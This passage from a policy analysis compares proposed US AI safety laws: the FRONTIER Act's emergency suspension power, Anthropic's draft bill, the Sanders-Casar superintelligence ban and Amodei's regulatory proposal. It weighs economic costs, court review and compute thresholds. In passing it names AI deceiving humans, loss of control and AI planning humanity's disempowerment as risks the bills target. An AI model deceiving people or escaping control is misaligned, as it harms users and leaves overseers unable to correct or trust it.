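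The routine result also depends on what customers would do without the model. If they could get $47 billion of the same benefits from a rival, only $3 billion would depend on Model B, less than its expected loss of $5 billion, so the model would fail. The bill doesn't specify which comparison the verifier should make. Measuring benefits against the next best model would be more sensible, but it would make each developer's result depend on what its competitors had released.

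### Whether a court could consider the cost

Courts could review a provisional order under the FRONTIER Act only to decide a constitutional claim. A judge blocked the first drilling moratorium in the Gulf of Mexico after 25 days. At that point, a provisional order under the Act would still have had almost three weeks to run. A developer could challenge a final order in the federal trial court in Washington, which could suspend or overturn it only if it was arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion or otherwise unlawful.

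That limit would stop courts from considering economic harm as part of the test for an injunction, which is mainly how it entered the Gulf case. Under the bill, a judge could not suspend a lawful order because it was doing too much economic damage. The government would also not have to prove irreparable harm when it asked the court to enforce an order.

A developer would have to argue that ignoring the cost was itself arbitrary. In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), the Supreme Court held that an agency acts arbitrarily if it ignores an important aspect of a problem or relies on factors that Congress did not intend it to consider. The developer could use the first half of that rule, because the bill says the Secretary "may" issue an order after finding a risk. That wording leaves the Secretary a choice, and the effect on a hospital or power company that relies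 on the model is surely an important aspect of the problem. *Michigan v. EPA* would help this argument, because the Court there treated attention to cost as a normal part of deciding whether to regulate.

The government could rely on the second half. Congress would have named benefits in the routine test but not in the emergency power, which suggests that it left them out on purpose. The emergency power also lacks the word "appropriate", on which the decision in *Michigan* depended.

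The government has the better argument about whether a risk exists, because cost doesn't affect that. The developer has a fair argument about how the Secretary should respond to the risk. A court would probably let the Secretary consider cost when choosing between a suspension and a milder restriction, without requiring proof that the order's benefits exceeded its costs. Deaths that the order might cause, for instance by shutting down software in an intensive care unit, would be harder to ignore, since the purpose of the power is to prevent deaths. Congress could avoid years of litigation by adding a sentence that says whether cost counts.

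### An emergency power in the Commerce Department

The Commerce Department is legally responsible for fostering and promoting American commerce, so the FRONTIER Act would give a safety power to the cabinet member whose main job is to help business. An Under Secretary for AI Security would write the rules and license the verifiers, but the Secretary would appoint that official and could issue, renew or lift an order without the Under Secretary's agreement. The Secretary would have a dual mandate similar to the one Congress took away from the Atomic Energy Commission.

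The danger lies mostly in decisions not to suspend a model, where cost could have the most influence and nobody outside the department would see it. A Secretary who suspends a model must publish a final order, with some redactions, and defend it in court. But if the Secretary decides against a suspension because it would cost too much, the bill doesn't require an explanation, and since *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), courts have generally presumed that they cannot review an agency's decision not to enforce the law.

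Under the bill, federal officials, including the President, may restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk only through this power. A President who disagreed with the Secretary would have to pressure or replace them.

The department has practical advantages. It already runs CAISI, the government's main body for testing AI models, and enforces export controls that cost American companies sales. It could also start work sooner than a new agency. If Congress keeps the power there, it could require the Secretary to answer every referral from a verifier in writing, so that a refusal on economic grounds would at least be on record.

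### The sponsors' case, and models below the threshold

The FRONTIER Act's sponsors address economic growth mainly by limiting which companies the bill covers. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026), Trahan promises protection "without slowing the innovation that keeps America competitive". Representative Scott Franklin emphasises that start-ups would escape most of the requirements. The sponsors also expect developers to benefit from one national standard instead of differing state rules. Representative Suhas Subramanyam, another sponsor, calls the bill imperfect but thinks Congress could pass it.

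The emergency power applies to developers of any size, but only to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most Claude models released that year had used less, including some that advanced the frontier. He credited most of the recent growth in capability to better algorithms and said public estimates of Claude's training compute had typically been too high.

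The bill counts the operations used in fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as in the original training run. If Kaplan counted the same way, the Secretary could not have suspended most of 2026's Claude models, however dangerous they were. Officials might not know which models were covered, because the bill doesn't require developers' published reports to state how many operations a model's training used.

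The department could not correct this by regulation. The Under Secretary must review the threshold at least every two years and consider better algorithms, but the U.S. House of Representatives text only allows the threshold to be raised, so more capable models will keep falling below it as algorithms improve. Any increase must also take into account its effect on the companies covered, which is one of the few places where the bill directs an official to consider business.

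An order would therefore cause less economic harm, and provide less protection, than it first appears. A developer whose largest model was suspended could move customers to a smaller one. The bill partly limits this, because an order also covers modified versions of the suspended model and any later model trained largely on its outputs. But a small model built independently, or before the order, could stay on sale. The threshold also gives companies a reason to pursue the commercial value of dangerous capabilities at 9 × 10^25 operations, where the Secretary has no power over them.

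### Anthropic's draft

Anthropic's draft defines catastrophe similarly, as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, and requires the harm to be foreseeable and imminent. The main difference is who decides, because the government could block a model only by proving such a risk to a court, as The Next Web reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). The FRONTIER Act would stop a model first and let its developer go to court later, whereas under Anthropic's draft, customers and anyone trying to misuse the model would keep access to it while the government made its case.

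A court's role could also make the economy a consideration again, through the usual test for an injunction. If the final law kept that test, a judge would weigh economic growth against the risk of catastrophe, with less expertise than an agency and perhaps only days to decide. The judge would not consider economic costs if the law limited the decision to whether the risk existed.

Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the FRONTIER Act, partly because the people who evaluate models would not need a licence. The draft would also override some state laws, in wording that Anthropic conceded was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite. The argument for involving a court is that a government could use an emergency power to punish a company it disliked or to help that company's rivals. That danger is real, but a court could guard against it by reviewing an order either before or soon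 after it is issued.

### A pause that Congress would impose itself

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would leave much less to a regulator. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a one-page summary by Sanders and Casar, defines superintelligence as AI that matches or exceeds human performance across a broad range of tasks, or could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The bill would ban anyone from building or releasing it. Companies that broke the law would face a "corporate death penalty", and individuals up to 20 years in prison.

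The bill would also pause work on systems trained with 10^25 or more operations, a much lower threshold than the FRONTIER Act's, according to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026). The pause would start immediately and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Companies would then need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. They would have to submit plans before developing a model and get final approval before releasing it, according to *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (Roll Call, 2026).

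According to the sponsors' summary, the department would mainly monitor frontier models and supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities and the destruction of any superintelligence. The summary mentions no duty concerning jobs, innovation or competitiveness. An advisory board of AI experts would give the department scientific and technical advice. The summary describes a narrow safety mandate, but a court would look at the exact words of the test for approving a model, and a word like "appropriate" could oblige the department to consider cost.

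Congress would make the largest economic decision by starting the pause. The executive branch would then control its length, because it would hire the staff and write the rules. A President who opposed the pause could end it quickly with a small department and minimal rules, while one who favoured it could prolong it by leaving posts empty, and neither would have to mention the economy. The slow return of drilling permits in 2010 and 2011 shows how much unfinished rules can lengthen a pause. A new department would have to write its rules from scratch while competing with AI companies for experts.

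The bill could also reach models already on sale. In Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), a libertarian critique, Del Schlangen points out that the bill bans any system with one "precursor" trait, meaning one that "could lead to" superintelligence. One such trait is the capacity to automate AI research or greatly accelerate it. The sponsors say in their press release that today's models can automate research to build smarter AI. Another is the capacity to deceive humans, which on a broad reading would cover most chatbots.

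The cost would be much higher if the ban on precursors applied to existing models. They provide half of AI's near-term value in Bayesian Investor's median case, and customers would lose that half too, at least until developers had removed the banned capabilities. Schlangen also objects that the criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones. Because violators could go to prison and the boundary of what is banned is vague, companies would probably give up some harmless work to avoid the risk.

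Casar answers that the bill would not pause all AI, and that the technology could still bring medical breakthroughs. Sanders argues that if AI companies' leaders admit they are losing control, it is irresponsible to let them make their products more advanced. The sponsors present the bill as a way to stop "AI oligarchs" from building machines that humans cannot control (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*). Several employees of leading AI companies support it, including a safety researcher at OpenAI. A software engineer at Google DeepMind called existential catastrophe the most likely outcome of the current path (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*), and for someone who believes that, preventing it matters far more than keeping today's models.

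The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, praised the bill's sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but asked for "a more measured approach". Some people in the technology industry object to a compulsory American pause without an international agreement, because the work could move abroad. The bill would require the department to work with the State Department on such agreements, and its sponsors want export controls, but the pause would begin before any other country had agreed to one.

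The bill has little chance of passing a Congress with Republican majorities, as Cappelletti noted. In November, Casar suggested a "skinny bill" that would ban only recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly designs better AI, and thought it might attract some Republicans. Customers could keep today's models under such a ban, so most of the cost would fall on developers. The skinny bill would need to define recursive self-improvement clearly. According to Reason, the larger bill uses the term once and doesn't define it.

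### Amodei's division of labour

In June 2026, before any of these bills, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed giving the regulator a safety task and dealing with jobs elsewhere. The proposal is patterned on the Federal Aviation Administration. Qualified outsiders would test every AI model above a computing threshold for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. The government could block or reverse a release if the tests showed an unacceptable risk. It could not use this power for any other purpose, so it could not keep a model off the market only because it threatened jobs.

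One reason for this division is that regulators often lack the information to make good decisions about complicated economic trade-offs, a point Amodei takes from the economist Friedrich Hayek. A team that can test whether a model helps make a pathogen has no special knowledge of what the model is worth to a bank. Focusing on the four risks also gives the agency a task that outsiders can check and gives companies less reason to lobby it about growth.

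The division is incomplete because someone must still decide which risks are unacceptable. The FAA can compare an aircraft with standards developed over decades of accidents. An AI regulator would have few such standards at first, and officials who knew that a model was worth $50 billion might find its risks easier to accept. If Congress wanted a regulator concerned only with safety, it would also have to avoid giving it a duty to encourage its industry, as the FAA has.

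Amodei proposes helping workers through separate policies, including better government statistics on jobs lost to AI and wage insurance, which replaces part of the lost pay when someone has to take a lower-paid job. Employers could get tax incentives to keep staff, and workers could get training and help finding jobs. If AI permanently reduced the demand for labour, the government would provide long-term income support, perhaps a universal basic income, funded by taxes on AI companies or capital gains.

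Some of these policies would work equally well for job losses caused by a pause. An electrician who left a cancelled data centre for a lower-paid job could claim wage insurance, as long as Congress didn't require proof that AI caused the job loss. The same statistics could show how many such workers there were. The regulator then wouldn't need to estimate the losses or hold back an order because of them.

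The policies would be harder to pay for during a pause. Amodei expects AI's productivity gains to offset the policies' cost and fast growth to provide the tax revenue. A pause would delay those gains and reduce AI companies' profits just as builders and suppliers began to make claims. Congress could tax AI companies beforehand to build up a fund, as employers' payroll taxes build up unemployment insurance reserves in good years.

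Amodei would also speed up the approval of new drugs, which typically takes seven to eight years. One way would be to accept computer simulations in place of some animal tests once the simulations prove reliable. The essay presents faster approval as a way to handle the many more discoveries that better AI would bring, but it could also make up for some of the delay caused by a pause. If a pause delayed a drug's discovery by a year and faster approval saved a year, patients would get the drug no later than under today's rules. The Food and Drug Administration would be responsible for that change, and the AI regulator would have no part in it.
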